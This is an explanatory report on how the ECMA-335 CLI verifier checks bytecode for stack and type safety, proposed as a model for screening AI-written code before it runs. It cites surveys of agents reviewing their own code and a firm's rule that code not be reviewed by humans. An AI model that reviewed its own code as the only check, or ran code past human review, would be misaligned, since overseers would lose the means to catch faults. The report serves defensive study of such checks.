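# Load-time bytecode verification in the Common Language Infrastructure as a template for checking AI-generated code before it runs

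## How a CLI program gets from source code to execution, and where a check can be placed

The Common Language Infrastructure (CLI) is a technical standard that defines a file format for executable code and an environment that loads and executes such files. The current text is the sixth edition of ECMA-335, published by the standards body Ecma International as *Common Language Infrastructure (CLI)* (2012). Warren (2018), in *Taking a look at the ECMA-335 Standard for .NET*, dates the first edition to December 2001. Microsoft's .NET is the best-known implementation, and the open-source Mono is another.

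The standard describes a procedure called verification, in which software called the verifier examines a program's code before it runs and rejects whatever it cannot show to be type-safe. A type-safe program uses every value only in ways the value's type allows (it does not treat a number as a memory address, for instance), so it reaches memory only through permitted operations. The designers had in mind code that people had written and compilers had translated. Large language models now write a good deal of code too, and some of it runs before anyone has read it. Verification is an obvious candidate for screening such code because it happens before execution and needs no human reader. How suitable it is depends on exactly what the verifier examines and when.

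### From a C# method to machine code

Take a very small method (a named piece of a program that other parts can call) in C#, Microsoft's main language for .NET:

```csharp
static int Add(int a, int b)
{
    return a + b;
}
```

The C# compiler translates this into Common Intermediate Language (CIL), whose instructions are for an imaginary machine defined by the standard rather than for a real processor. Programmers call such instructions bytecode. The body of `Add` compiles to four instructions: load the first argument, load the second, add, and return.

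```
ldarg.0
ldarg.1
add
ret
```

Alongside the CIL, the compiler writes metadata, a set of tables describing the program's types, methods and fields and those it references from elsewhere. For `Add`, the tables hold the method's name, its class and its signature, which specifies two 32-bit integer parameters and a 32-bit integer result. The file also gives the types of each method's local variables and the amount of working space the method needs. Ecma International points out that because the compiled program includes these declarations, the software that later turns CIL into machine code can type-check each method body against them without the source. Machine code normally has no such declarations, so a checker that starts from it has to reconstruct them or do without.

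An assembly contains CIL and metadata, and is usually stored as a .dll or .exe file. It has the same form whether the source code was written in C#, Visual Basic or COBOL. It also contains a manifest, which describes the assembly itself, including its version and the other files that belong to it.

Directions on Microsoft (2001), an analyst firm's account from the year .NET was new, describes what happens when the program starts. First, a class loader reads the metadata and the manifest and finds the right version of every component the program needs. If `Add` sits next to a method that prints the result, for example, the loader has to find the library with the printing routine. Next, the verifier checks the code for invalid operations, such as using an integer as a function pointer (the address of code to jump to). The just-in-time (JIT) compiler then translates the CIL into machine code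 for the computer's processor.

According to Microsoft's *Running Code*, the just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates each method when the program first calls it, and later calls reuse the result. Microsoft's *Compiling MSIL to Native Code* (MSIL is an older name for CIL) explains that a program may never call some of its methods, and translating those would waste time and memory. Each processor type has its own JIT compiler, so one assembly can run on several kinds of machine. A good JIT compiler on a desktop processor can reduce the body of `Add` to one arithmetic instruction and a return.

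Microsoft's *Type Safety and Security*, which describes the older .NET Framework, places verification inside JIT compilation, where it examines the metadata and CIL of the one method about to become machine code. Each method is therefore checked before it runs, but the program can start before all its methods have been checked. It could open a file, overwrite half of it and only then call a method that fails the check. A tool that checks the entire assembly beforehand avoids this, but it may examine code that never runs.

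Microsoft's pages also differ on whether verification is compulsory. According to *Managed execution process*, code "must pass a verification process", but the page on type safety calls verification optional and adds that the runtime skips it for code with permission to bypass it. Code may therefore run without a check that the standard defines.

### The evaluation stack

CIL instructions take their operands from the evaluation stack and leave their results there. This is why the four instructions of `Add` mention no variables or registers, and why `add` does not specify what it adds. An instruction can put an item on top of the stack (push it) or take the top item off (pop it). Each method starts with its own empty stack.

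The shortest useful illustration pushes 2, pushes 3 and adds.

| Instruction | What happens | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| `ldc.i4 2` | pushes the constant 2 | 2 (int32) |
| `ldc.i4 3` | pushes the constant 3 | 2 (int32), 3 (int32) |
| `add` | pops both items, pushes their sum | 5 (int32) |

(A real C# compiler, given `2 + 3`, does the sum itself and emits one instruction that pushes 5. In `Add` the two arguments take the place of the constants.)

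The types in the last column matter more for what follows than the values do. CIL uses the same `add` instruction for whole numbers and floating-point numbers, but processors have different instructions for the two. The JIT compiler therefore has to work out the types on the stack at each `add` to translate it. The standard ensures that the type of each item on the stack can be deduced at every point in a method's CIL. The value of `a + b` depends on the call, but its type, a 32-bit integer, is fixed before the program starts.

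So the compiler already needs much of the information a checker needs. If someone deletes the second push from the example, the `add` has one operand where it needs two, and a person can find this error by reading through the instructions by hand, without executing any of them. The verifier does essentially the same thing, with rules for branches and for the more dangerous types.

### Why check the bytecode

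The C# compiler rejects source code that misuses types, but a further check is still useful because people who run an assembly usually have only the file, not source they trust. The file may have come from the C# compiler, from another compiler with a bug in it, or from a person who wrote CIL directly to do something C# forbids. The standard supports writing CIL directly by including a text notation, which an assembler turns into an ordinary assembly. The CLI's designers expected assemblies to be passed around as files, and Ecma International lists downloading them among the services that metadata supports.

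Running code from an unknown producer in its own process reduces the risk, because the operating system gives each process its own range of memory addresses and the processor blocks attempts to reach outside it. But the CLI keeps its threads and heaps (the areas of memory where objects live) in one shared address space, so the hardware doesn't separate two assemblies in the same process. If one assembly can turn an arbitrary number into a reference to an object, it can read or overwrite the other's data.

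The CLI's designers cared about type safety because it can isolate code in place of process boundaries. According to Microsoft, when code is type-safe, the runtime can isolate assemblies from each other, and components can share a process safely even if their owner trusts them to different degrees. When code is not type-safe, the runtime loses control over the code's memory access and cannot stop it from calling native routines (ordinary machine code outside the runtime's control) and doing damage there.

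Bytecode in an assembly is a good form to check because all the source languages share it and it still has its types. A check on source code requires access to the source and a separate version for every language, and it leaves the compiler's output unexamined. A check on machine code comes after the types are gone and requires a version for every processor. The CLI also has some useful checks during execution, such as throwing an exception when a program tries to unpack an object as the wrong type. But these stop a program only after it has started, and they take time whenever the program reaches them.

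### Three settings for generated code

What a check would have to deliver depends on what happens to generated code after a model has written it.

Developers often have a model write a change and then submit it as a pull request, which colleagues review before the change is merged into the project. The safeguard here is a human reviewer, and reviewers are not keeping up. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared software firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents, using differences in when firms adopted them. The August version reports that agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, with no statistically significant rise in finished work, and attributes the gap to a bottleneck in review. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the November update found that pull requests rose by 35.7%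 and the time from submission to approval by 56.1%.

The queue of code awaiting review is growing. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of those who answered the question, 56% said keeping up with the volume of review had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. It is less clear whether reviewers have started approving code without checking it properly. In the survey, 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Woodruff had expected rubber-stamping but dropped the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's data, in which review became slower and more demanding and bug reports did not rise significantly. Woodruff also concedes that the firms in those data, which pay for engineering analytics,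 may be more disciplined than most.

Adding a second model as reviewer is the common response. In a survey that a vendor of AI review tools sponsored, which Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. Newman and colleagues found no sign that developers who use AI for review have less trouble keeping up. (They have slightly more, probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI.)

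A bytecode check would help these reviewers if it ruled out some class of fault entirely, so that they could stop looking for it. This is hard because the project's own compiler has already caught the plain type errors. Most complaints in the survey are instead about changes that are too large, changes that may not address the right problem, and code that passes its tests but is subtly incorrect. A false alarm does little harm here, because someone only has to rewrite twenty lines.

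Some firms no longer have people review code. Newman and colleagues quote the company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." When an agent executes its own code at once, there isn't even a merge at which someone could intervene. Suppose a user wants the totals from forty spreadsheets in one table. The agent writes a short program, compiles it, runs it and deletes it, all within a minute. A check on that program has to run quickly and without a person. It should cover the whole program before the first instruction executes, because a job that stops halfway can itself do harm. False acceptances are much worse than false rejections, because the agent can try again after a rejection, but nobody is there to notice a bad program that was accepted. Memory safety is also not enough, because the program runs with the agent's permissions, and type-safe code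 can still delete the folder with the forty spreadsheets.

The plug-in is the setting closest to what the CLI's designers had in mind. A user has a model write an assembly, and a host application, such as a drawing program, loads it into its own process to gain a new feature. The host's maker doesn't know which model wrote the assembly or what the user typed. The plug-in shares an address space with the host's data, including the unsaved drawing. The check therefore has to protect the host's memory against any file, even a deliberately hostile one, and the host needs another way to limit which of its own functions and which library functions the plug-in may call. Rejection is a bigger nuisance here than for an agent, because the person who sees the error message may not be able to program.

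### What would count as success

The answers to four questions determine whether the CLI verifier can serve as a template for checking AI-generated code before it runs, and evidence could show that any of those answers is no.

1. Does the check work whoever wrote the code? The verdict has to depend on the assembly and on nothing about its origin, and it has to hold up against a producer who is trying to get a bad program through. One accepted program that breaks type safety is enough to show a hole.
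2. Does it exclude the faults that matter? One can take the faults that people have actually found in generated code and count how many of them the check would reject.
3. Does it accept enough useful programs? A checker that rejects everything never lets a bad program past. Ecma International mentions this very procedure and grants that it is correct and efficient, though "not particularly useful". The measure is how many working programs a real checker turns away, and how much rewriting would get them through.
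4. Is it available in practice? Somebody in one of the three settings should be able to switch the check on, in a runtime that still receives support, and have it apply to the code they are about to run.

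## Stack discipline: how the verifier follows the evaluation stack without running the program

An instruction that takes two items from an evaluation stack holding only one may read memory that belongs to something else. Any check for type safety therefore has to track how many items are on the stack. The CLI verifier does this one method at a time. For each instruction, it works out a stack state, which consists of the number of items on the stack when execution reaches that instruction and the type of each item. A method fails if the verifier cannot find a valid stack state for some instruction that execution could reach.

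### Where instructions begin

The verifier has to locate the instructions before it can follow them, and they vary in length. `ret` takes one byte, 2A in hexadecimal. `ldc.i4 42`, which pushes the constant 42, takes five bytes, with 20 for the opcode and 2A 00 00 00 for the constant. A branch to the second byte of `ldc.i4 42` would therefore execute `ret`, and an attacker could hide other instructions in constants the same way.

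The rules that Ecma International lays down make this impossible. The instructions of a method form one unbroken run of bytes, each starting where the previous one stops, with no raw data in between. Only the first byte of an instruction is a valid branch target, and every branch has to land on such a byte within its own method. Even code that nothing jumps to has to decode into complete instructions. (Some instructions start with a prefix that changes their meaning. A branch may land on the prefix but not just behind it.)

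*Verifier to check intermediate language*, a Microsoft patent by Gordon, Syme and colleagues, describes the verifier for what became .NET. The verifier handles all this in a quick first pass, decoding the method from start to end and filling in two bitmaps, each with one bit per byte of code. One bitmap marks where instructions start, and the other marks where basic blocks start. A basic block is a run of instructions that execution enters only at the top. The verifier can then check a branch target by looking up a single bit.

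### Simulating a method on types

Take a C# method that chooses between two numbers:

```csharp
static int Pick(bool flag)
{
    return flag ? 7 : 3;
}
```

A compiler can translate it into eight bytes of CIL:

```
    ldarg.0         // push flag
    brfalse.s L1    // pop it; if it is false, jump to L1
    ldc.i4.7        // push 7
    br.s L2         // jump to L2
L1: ldc.i4.3        // push 3
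L2: ret
```

The simulation starts at the first instruction with an empty stack. For each instruction, the standard lists the types it needs on top of the stack and the types it leaves there. The verifier applies that change to the simulated stack without doing the computation, so `ldc.i4.7` pushes the type "int32" but not the value 7. Control passes to the next instruction except after an unconditional branch such as `br.s`, a return, or an instruction that throws an exception. A conditional branch can lead to the next instruction or to its target, and a `switch` can lead to many targets.

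| Offset | Instruction | Stack state before | Stack state after | Control can go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `ldarg.0` | empty | int32 | 1 |
| 1 | `brfalse.s L1` | int32 | empty | 3 or 6 |
| 3 | `ldc.i4.7` | empty | int32 | 4 |
| 4 | `br.s L2` | int32 | int32 | 7 |
| 6 | `L1: ldc.i4.3` | empty | int32 | 7 |
| 7 | `L2: ret` | int32 | empty | (end) |

(`flag` is a bool, but small integer types expand to 32 bits on the evaluation stack, so the state lists it as int32.)

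After `brfalse.s`, the verifier's simulated stack is empty, and execution can continue at offset 3 or offset 6. Suppose the verifier takes offset 3 first and saves offset 6 for later. It simulates the push of 7 and the jump, reaches `ret` with one int32 on the stack, and records that state for `ret`. Then it goes back to offset 6 with the empty stack, simulates the push of 3, and reaches `ret` a second time.

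`ret` already has a stored state, so the verifier must merge it with the new one. The merge fails if the two stacks hold different numbers of items. Otherwise, the verifier merges the types slot by slot, using rules that belong with type safety. Here both paths leave one int32 on the stack, so the stored state stays the same. `ret` then takes the int32 specified by the method's signature. Gordon and colleagues also require the stack to be empty after that, and it is.

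Deleting `ldc.i4.3` makes L1 and L2 both label the `ret`. The stack is empty when control arrives there from `brfalse.s` but holds one int32 when it arrives from `br.s`. Because the depths differ, the merge fails and the verifier rejects the method. If the method ran anyway, `Pick(true)` might still return 7, but `Pick(false)` would have nothing to return, and the standard does not specify what happens when such code runs. A person or model writing C# cannot make this mistake, because the compiler decides where the pushes go. It can come only from a faulty compiler or hand-written CIL.

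When one method calls another, the verifier looks up the called method's signature in the metadata, pops the argument types off the simulated stack and pushes the declared return type, without following the call into the method's body. It checks that the called method really returns that type when it verifies that method. A tool can therefore verify the methods of an assembly in any order.

Exceptions add control-flow paths that don't appear as branch instructions. Code anywhere inside a `try` block may throw, and control then jumps to a handler. The runtime discards whatever was on the evaluation stack, so the verifier assumes that the stack holds only the exception object when a `catch` handler begins.

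### Loops, and why the procedure ends

The standard requires the verifier to "simulate all possible control flow paths". The verifier does this by merging the paths that meet after each `if` into one stored state and continuing from there only once. If it followed every path separately, it would never finish a program with a loop, which has infinitely many paths, and even thirty `if` statements in a row would give it 2³⁰ paths, over a billion.

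Gordon and colleagues write the procedure out in terms of a set of pending pairs, each consisting of an instruction's address and a stack state. (Their version also tracks local variables, left out here.)

1. Begin with one pair: the first instruction and an empty stack.
2. If no pairs are left, accept the method. Otherwise take one out.
3. If the instruction has no stored state, store this one and simulate the instruction. Reject the method if the state does not meet the instruction's requirements. Otherwise add a pair for every place where control can go next.
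4. If the instruction does have a stored state, merge the two and reject the method if the merge fails. If the result equals the stored state, drop the pair. If the result is more general, simulate the instruction again with the merged state.
5. Go back to step 2.

Here is a method that counts its argument down to zero:

```
Head: ldarg.0
      brfalse.s Done    // leave the loop when n is 0
      ldarg.0
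      ldc.i4.1
      sub
      starg.s 0         // n = n - 1
      br.s Head
Done: ret
```

The verifier stores an empty stack at `Head`, works through the body, and reaches `br.s Head` with the stack empty again. The new state equals the stored one, so step 4 drops the pair. The verifier simulates eight instructions, once each, whatever argument the caller passes. If that argument is −1, the running program loops 4,294,967,295 times, because the subtraction wraps around from the lowest integer to the highest.

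Suppose the loop body also pushed a constant just before `br.s Head`. The branch would then reach `Head` with one item on the stack, but the stored state for `Head` has none, so the merge would fail. This failure is correct because each iteration of the running program would leave another item on the stack, so the depth at `Head` would be different each time.

In some loops, the stack depths agree but the types do not. Suppose a loop keeps one object reference on the stack, a string on entry and a list when the backward branch returns. The verifier merges the two into a more general type and simulates the body again with that type. An instruction that needs a string now fails, although it passed the first time.

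Gordon and colleagues argue that these repeat visits must eventually end. An instruction is revisited only if its stored state has become more general, and a type can become only so general because every class hierarchy ends at the root class, `Object`. For a method with $n$ instructions and at most $d$ items on its stack, and a class hierarchy $h$ levels deep, each of the $d$ slots can become more general at most $h$ times, leaving interfaces aside. The verifier therefore simulates at most $n(1 + dh)$ instructions. A hostile plug-in with a contrived class hierarchy can bring the number of simulated instructions closer to this limit, but it cannot make the verifier hang.

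Ordinary code stays close to $n$. Gordon and colleagues say that repeat visits are rare and that the stack is usually empty between basic blocks. Their verifier also saves memory by storing states only at the start of basic blocks, so it stores four states for `Pick` instead of six. If a `switch` sends the same state to twenty places, the verifier keeps only one copy.

### What the verifier gives up by ignoring values

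Because the verifier throws values away, it cannot tell which way a branch will go. The following method is supposed to return an int32, and on every run it does:

```
     ldc.i4.0
     brtrue.s Bad    // never taken, since the value is always 0
     ldc.i4.7
     ret
Bad: ret             // nothing on the stack to return
```

The verifier simulates both outcomes of `brtrue.s`, finds an empty stack at `Bad`, and rejects the method. It would be easy to make it a little cleverer here by letting it keep track of constants. The standard rules that out for its algorithm, which is meant to fix the least that every implementation has to accept. And extra cleverness would only move the boundary, because no procedure can decide for every program whether a given branch is ever taken. (This is a version of the halting problem. Following both sides of a branch is easy by comparison.)

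Code with dead branches like this is mostly a curiosity. A more plausible example of a valid method that the verifier rejects is one that pushes a value if `flag` is true, does some other work, and later pops the value if `flag` is true. Every run leaves the stack balanced, but the verifier rejects the method because the stack depths are 0 and 1 where the two paths meet after the first test. A compiler can avoid this by keeping the value in a local variable instead of on the stack, so I don't think the restriction rules out many useful programs.

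By simulating the program instead of running it, the verifier gains speed and a verdict that covers every input. A test suite that only calls `Pick(true)` could miss the deleted push, but the verifier will catch it because it simulates both sides of the branch.

Code that no path reaches is a different case from the branch to `Bad`. Gordon and colleagues decode it in the first pass but leave it out of the simulation. An unreachable `pop` on an empty stack therefore does not cause a method to fail verification, and it is harmless because it can never run.

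### Declared depth and the single forward pass

Each method has a header before its code that declares the maximum number of items its evaluation stack will hold, regardless of their size in bytes. The maximum is 1 for `Pick` and 2 for the countdown. Ecma International requires this declaration so that a simple JIT compiler can allocate its internal tables before it reads the code.

A producer could declare a maximum stack depth that is too low. A compiler that made room for one item but had to track two might write past the end of its table, so the declared maximum must be checked. Gordon and colleagues' verifier rejects a method as soon as the simulated stack exceeds that maximum, and such a method is invalid under the standard.

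The standard also accommodates simple compilers by restricting the code itself. A single pass through the instructions, in file order, must be enough to infer the exact stack state at every one of them. Control does not fall through to an instruction that comes right after an unconditional branch, so the pass has no state to carry over. If an earlier branch targets the instruction, the state is known from that branch, as at L1 in `Pick`, which follows `br.s L2` but is also the target of `brfalse.s`. Otherwise, the stack at that point must be empty, and a later branch that arrives with something on the stack makes the method invalid.

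Earlz (2012), in *Why is this .Net IL not verifiable?*, posted a method that ran into this rule. Cut down to its essentials, it looks like this:

```
       ldc.i4.1
       br.s Later
Back:  pop
       ret
Later: br.s Back
```

In execution order, the code is fine. It pushes one item, jumps forward, jumps back to `Back`, and pops the item. But a pass in file order reaches `Back` before any branch to it, so it has to assume the stack is empty there and finds a `pop` with nothing to pop. The answer Earlz received attributes the rejection to the requirement that the stack "must be determinable in a single forward scan of IL".

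The same rule can distort the count of items on the stack. Gapotchenko (2009), in *More MS-compatible stack depth calculation*, gives a method that pushes three strings and, after each of the first two, jumps over a `nop`, an instruction that does nothing. On the only possible execution path, the stack grows to three items. But the first `nop` follows an unconditional branch and no branch targets it, so a pass in file order has to assume an empty stack there and carry that assumption to the next label, where the branch arrives with one item on the stack. Cecil, a library for reading and writing assemblies, calculated a depth of 2 for this method. Gapotchenko calls the code unverifiable but reports that it works on Microsoft's .NET Framework and that some obfuscators (tools that scramble programs to make them hard to read) generate such code.

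Implementations were already looser than the standard, and .NET's developers have since dropped the rule. Their list of amendments to the standard, reposted by Charltsing (2025) as *ECMA-335 CLI 规范附录* ("addendum to the ECMA-335 CLI specification"), deletes the section on backward branches on the grounds that no mainstream .NET runtime enforced it and .NET compilers do not respect it. A checker that follows the 2012 text exactly would therefore reject working programs.

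Dropping the rule does not weaken the safety check. The rule was meant to keep compilers simple, and Earlz's method is harmless. A verifier can visit each instruction only once even without the rule. *Single pass intermediate language verification algorithm* (Fedorov, 2004), a Microsoft patent application aimed at handheld devices, describes a verifier that works one instruction ahead of the JIT compiler and explicitly does without the rule. It follows control flow instead of file order and keeps a list of places still to visit. At an unconditional branch, it jumps straight to the target. If it has already processed the target, it merges the stack states and takes the next place from its list. In Earlz's method, it would go from the push to `Later` and then to `Back`, arriving with the required one item on the stack.

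When the compiler reaches a loop's backward branch, it has already translated the instructions at the branch's target. For a single visit to be safe, a merge there must either leave the stored state unchanged or fail, so the verifier would have to reject the loop with the string and the list. Fedorov also suggests a milder response to a failed check, in which the compiler replaces the offending basic block with code that throws an exception if execution reaches it. More programs would start that way, but an agent's unattended job could stop halfway.

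Java achieves single-pass verification by requiring more information from the producer. Java methods also declare how many stack slots they use, as Leroy explains in a survey of Java bytecode verification, and the original Java verifier was iterative, much like the procedure above. Since Java 6, however, class files (Java's counterpart to assemblies) can carry type maps, and from Java 7 on, newer file versions must. The compiler records the types on the stack and in the local variables for each branch target. The verifier goes through the method once, in file order, and checks at each branch that its computed state fits the map. It never has to merge states or revisit instructions, so it needs little memory. Klein, who built both an iterative and a "lightweight" Java verifier inside a proof assistant, intends the lightweight one for devices such as smart cards. The maps make files larger,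 and any tool that rewrites bytecode has to keep them up to date. They also come from the same untrusted producer as the code, so the verifier checks every entry against the instructions. A false map can therefore cause a good method to be rejected, but not a bad one to be accepted.

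## Type safety: which uses of values, references and pointers the verifier allows

Counting the items on the evaluation stack catches a missing operand but not an operand of the wrong type. If a method pushes an integer and then treats it as a string, the count is still correct, so the verifier can detect the mistake only by checking the types in the stack state.

Under Ecma International's definition, type-safe code stores a value only in a place whose declared type accepts it, and applies to a value only the operations that its exact type defines. The code also uses only fields and methods that it can access, which excludes another class's private fields. A value's exact type never changes.

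### What goes wrong if an integer passes for an object reference

An object reference refers to an object on the heap. In a typical runtime it is the object's memory address, but CIL code cannot access that address. The code cannot do arithmetic on object references or convert between them and numbers, and it can compare them only for equality. Instructions that create objects, such as `newobj`, produce new references.

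Suppose a careless verifier accepted an integer in place of a reference. Take a class `Account` with an integer field `Balance`, and a method whose only argument is an int32:

```
ldarg.0                        // an int32, not an Account
ldfld int32 Account::Balance   // read the field
ret
```

The JIT compiler turns `ldfld` into a machine instruction that reads memory at a fixed distance from the address in the reference, say 4 bytes. A caller who passes 1,000,000 gets the four bytes at address 1,000,004, whatever they happen to be. A plug-in could call this method in a loop and read the host's memory piece by piece, and with `stfld`, which writes a field, it could change that memory. (On a 64-bit machine an int32 reaches only the lowest addresses, but CIL also has a pointer-sized integer, `native int`.)

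Calling a virtual method through a forged reference would be even more dangerous. The runtime picks the code to run according to the object's exact type, which it usually finds through a pointer stored in the object. An attacker who controls the bytes at the forged address can therefore choose where the processor jumps.

The garbage collector relies on references too. As Gordon and colleagues explain, it copies objects to close the gaps between them and must then update every pointer to an object it has moved. If it follows a forged reference, it treats arbitrary bytes as an object. Converting a reference to an integer is also unsafe, because the collector does not update the integer when it moves the object.

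A program could also turn an integer into a reference indirectly. If it could treat an object with an integer field as an object with a string field in the same position, it could write a number into the field and read it back as a string reference. The verifier must therefore distinguish between object types as carefully as it distinguishes objects from integers. The CLI also lets a type's author choose the position of each field, and two fields may overlap. Ecma International therefore classifies any access to an object reference field that overlaps another field as unverifiable.

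### The types the verifier keeps track of

The verifier treats types as equal when confusing them cannot compromise memory safety, so it works with a smaller set of types than the programmer does, called verification types. Signed and unsigned integers of the same size share a verification type, and an enumeration (a type with named values, such as the days of the week) counts as the integer type it is built on. Most verification types stay the same on the evaluation stack, but integers smaller than 32 bits widen to int32.

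| Declared type | On the evaluation stack | Managed pointer to it |
|---|---|---|
| bool, int8, unsigned int8 | int32 | int8& |
| char, int16, unsigned int16 | int32 | int16& |
| int32, unsigned int32 | int32 | int32& |
| int64, unsigned int64 | int64 | int64& |
| float32 | float64 | float32& |
| String, or any other object type | the same type | String&, and so on |

A managed pointer, written with `&`, is a typed reference to a variable, field or array element. The last column separates types by size because a char variable still occupies two bytes in memory. If the verifier accepted a pointer to that variable as an `int32&`, a four-byte store through the pointer would overwrite the two bytes after the variable.

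Because of the widening, the verifier accepts some odd programs. A method can push 256 and store it in a bool variable, because both are int32 on the stack. The store keeps only the lowest byte, which is zero, so the variable becomes false. That is probably a bug, but it doesn't violate type safety, because the variable still holds a bool.

Some types exist only on the evaluation stack, so no variable or parameter can have them. `ldnull` pushes a null reference, which the verifier gives the null type because it can be used as a reference to any class. Boxing, the other common case, copies a plain value such as an int32 into a new object on the heap. The verifier records the result as "boxed int32", so it keeps track of the exact type of the value inside.

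### Which type may stand in for which

Most checks test whether a value of type Q may go where the program needs a value of type R. If it may, Q is *verifier-assignable-to* R, which the standard writes as R := Q. The verifier makes this check when a method stores a value in a variable or field, passes an argument or returns a result.

| Type of the value | Type required | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
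| int32 | bool | yes, both are int32 on the stack |
| int32 | int64 | no, the program must convert it explicitly |
| int32 | String | no |
| String | Object | yes, String is a subclass of Object |
| Object | String | no |
| null type | String | yes |
| boxed int32 | Object | yes |
| String array | Object array | yes |
| String& | Object& | no |

Assignability is transitive, so an object can be assigned to a variable of any class above its own in the hierarchy, or of any interface its class implements. (An interface is a named set of methods that a class implementing it must provide.) Generic code works for a type T chosen later, so the verifier cannot determine what T will be and allows a plain T to be assigned only to T.

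The last row is strict because a method can write through a pointer as well as read. Every string is an object, but if a method received a String& as an Object&, it could store an array in the caller's string variable, and the caller would go on using the array as a string. Pointers therefore need matching verification types. Arrays have the same problem, but the CLI accepts a String array as an Object array and has the runtime check each store.

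### Merging two types

Where two control paths meet, let S be the type already stored for a slot and T the type that has just arrived. Ecma International gives four rules, and the verifier applies the first that fits:

1. If a T may go where an S is required (S := T), the result is S.
2. Otherwise, if an S may go where a T is required (T := S), the result is T.
3. Otherwise, if both are object types, the result is their closest common supertype, meaning the most specific type that covers both.
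4. Otherwise the merge fails, and so does verification.

When a String arrives, rule 1 gives Object if the stored type is Object, and rule 2 gives String if the stored type is the null type.

The earlier method `Pick` pushed 7 or 3 depending on a flag, and both paths met at the `ret`. Replace the 3 with a piece of text, and the stored type is int32 when a String arrives. Neither can stand in for the other, and int32 is not an object type, so rules 1 to 3 do not apply and the merge fails. It would fail even if the next instruction were `pop`, which discards any value at all. (Outside verification, too, the garbage collector has to know whether a slot holds a reference.)

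Now let the method choose between a string and an array of integers:

```
    ldarg.0            // flag
    brfalse.s L1
    ldstr "seven"      // push a string
    br.s L2
L1: ldc.i4.3
    newarr int32       // push a new array of three integers
L2: ret
```

The stored type at L2 is String, and the incoming type is an int32 array. Rules 1 and 2 don't apply because neither type is an ancestor of the other. Rule 3 applies because both are object types. String's parent is Object, and the int32 array's parent is Array, whose parent is also Object, so the merged type is Object. If the method's declared return type is Object, `ret` is valid and the method passes verification.

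If the signature declares a String return type instead, the merge still gives Object, but verification fails at the next instruction, `ret`, because Object is not assignable to String. It fails even if every caller passes true and the method would always return a string.

Rule 3 picks the closest supertype to preserve as much information as possible. In an example from Gordon and colleagues, an InputStream and an OutputStream merge to Stream, so the code that follows can still call any method that all streams have. Merging can lose some information, however. A string and an array merge to Object, which does not record that both implement IEnumerable, the interface that lets a program go through their elements one by one. A compiler can avoid this loss by storing either value in a local variable of type IEnumerable before the paths meet, because the verifier permits each store as an ordinary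 assignment.

### Managed pointers

C# programmers use managed pointers whenever they pass an argument with the keyword `ref`:

```csharp
static void Increment(ref int n)
{
    n = n + 1;
}
```

A caller that writes `Increment(ref scores[3])` passes the method a pointer to that array element, so the method can change it directly. Such a pointer can refer to a location inside an object or to another method's local variable, which disappears when that method returns. *Verifying intermediate language code*, a second Microsoft patent by Syme, Gordon and colleagues, requires that the memory behind a pointer still be valid when the program uses it.

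The 2012 standard meets this requirement mostly by restricting where programs can keep managed pointers. A program may pass a managed pointer as an argument or keep it in a local variable, but may not store it in a static variable, an array element or a field, where the pointer could outlast the variable it points to. A managed pointer also cannot point to another managed pointer.

Verifiable code cannot do arithmetic on pointers. Adding 4 to a pointer to `scores[3]` gives a pointer to `scores[4]`, which is harmless if that element exists. But the verifier tracks neither the index nor the length of the array, so it cannot distinguish this case from one where the new pointer is past the end of the array. Ecma International warns that if arithmetic produces a managed pointer to an object's header or to a gap between objects, the garbage collector's behaviour is unspecified. C# has long required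 the keyword `unsafe` around ordinary pointer code. Microsoft's *Improving C# Memory Safety* (2026) describes a redesign in which the keyword will cover any code whose memory access the compiler cannot validate.

Returning a pointer is the hardest case. The following two instructions return a pointer to the method's own first local variable:

```
ldloca.s 0    // push a pointer to local variable 0
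ret
```

If a method returns a pointer to one of its local variables, the variable's memory is free for reuse once the method returns, so the caller's next call may fill it with something else, perhaps an object reference. If the pointer is an int32&, the caller can then overwrite that reference with a number of its choice. A pointer to a field of a heap object is safe to return because the garbage collector keeps the object alive while the pointer exists.

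Gordon and colleagues' verifier marks every pointer that is certain to point to the heap or to static data, and lets a method return only those. The 2012 standard is cruder. It makes calls to pointer-returning methods unverifiable, on the grounds that tracking this distinction in general is a burden. Microsoft's verifier had already allowed such returns in the .NET release code-named Whidbey, according to Duffy (2006), who lists object fields, static fields and array elements as safe targets. A method can also return a pointer that it received as an argument.

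Tail calls, in which a method releases its stack memory before the method it calls begins, involve a similar choice. The standard forbids passing any managed pointer in a verifiable tail call, because the verifier does not track which pointers lead into the memory being released. Syme and colleagues accept pointers to the heap or to an earlier method's variables, and reject only pointers to the current method's own variables. Their rule admits more programs, but the verifier has to keep track of more information about pointers.

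Arrays require one more kind of pointer. A program can use a String array as an Object array, so an Object& to one of its elements would let the program store a non-string there. The instruction `ldelema`, which produces pointers to elements, therefore checks at run time that the array's element type exactly matches the pointer's type. Generic code often needs a pointer only to call a method on an element. That call would be safe on an array whose element type is a subclass, but the check would reject the array.

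The prefix `readonly.` removes the check and makes the result a *controlled-mutability* managed pointer. A program can read through this pointer and call methods on the element, but it cannot store a new value through it or pass it as an ordinary pointer argument, so no object of the wrong type gets into the array. A value type's own methods may still change the value in place, so the pointer isn't strictly read-only. If one control-flow path produces a controlled-mutability pointer and another produces an ordinary pointer to the same type, the verifier treats the pointer as controlled-mutability where the paths join.

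The rules have loosened since 2012. The .NET developers' amendments in *ECMA-335 CLI 规范附录* allow managed pointers as fields of certain value types that must stay on the stack (declared in C# as `ref struct`). They also allow null managed pointers, which the 2012 text prohibited, and the runtime throws an exception if a program tries to use one. Anyone who screens current .NET code needs these newer rules too.

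### Memory that the program has not yet written

If a local variable of type String still contained bytes from an earlier call, the program could read them as a reference before storing a string there. This would be the same problem as using a forged integer as a reference. Verifiable methods must therefore set the `localsinit` flag, which makes the runtime fill local variables with zeros first, so that references start as null and integers start as 0.

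A verifier could instead prove that the method writes each variable before reading it. Compilers use this technique, called definite assignment analysis, to leave out unnecessary zeroing. Ecma International allows but does not require implementations to verify methods this way. It cites measurements on C++ in which zeroing had almost no effect on speed.

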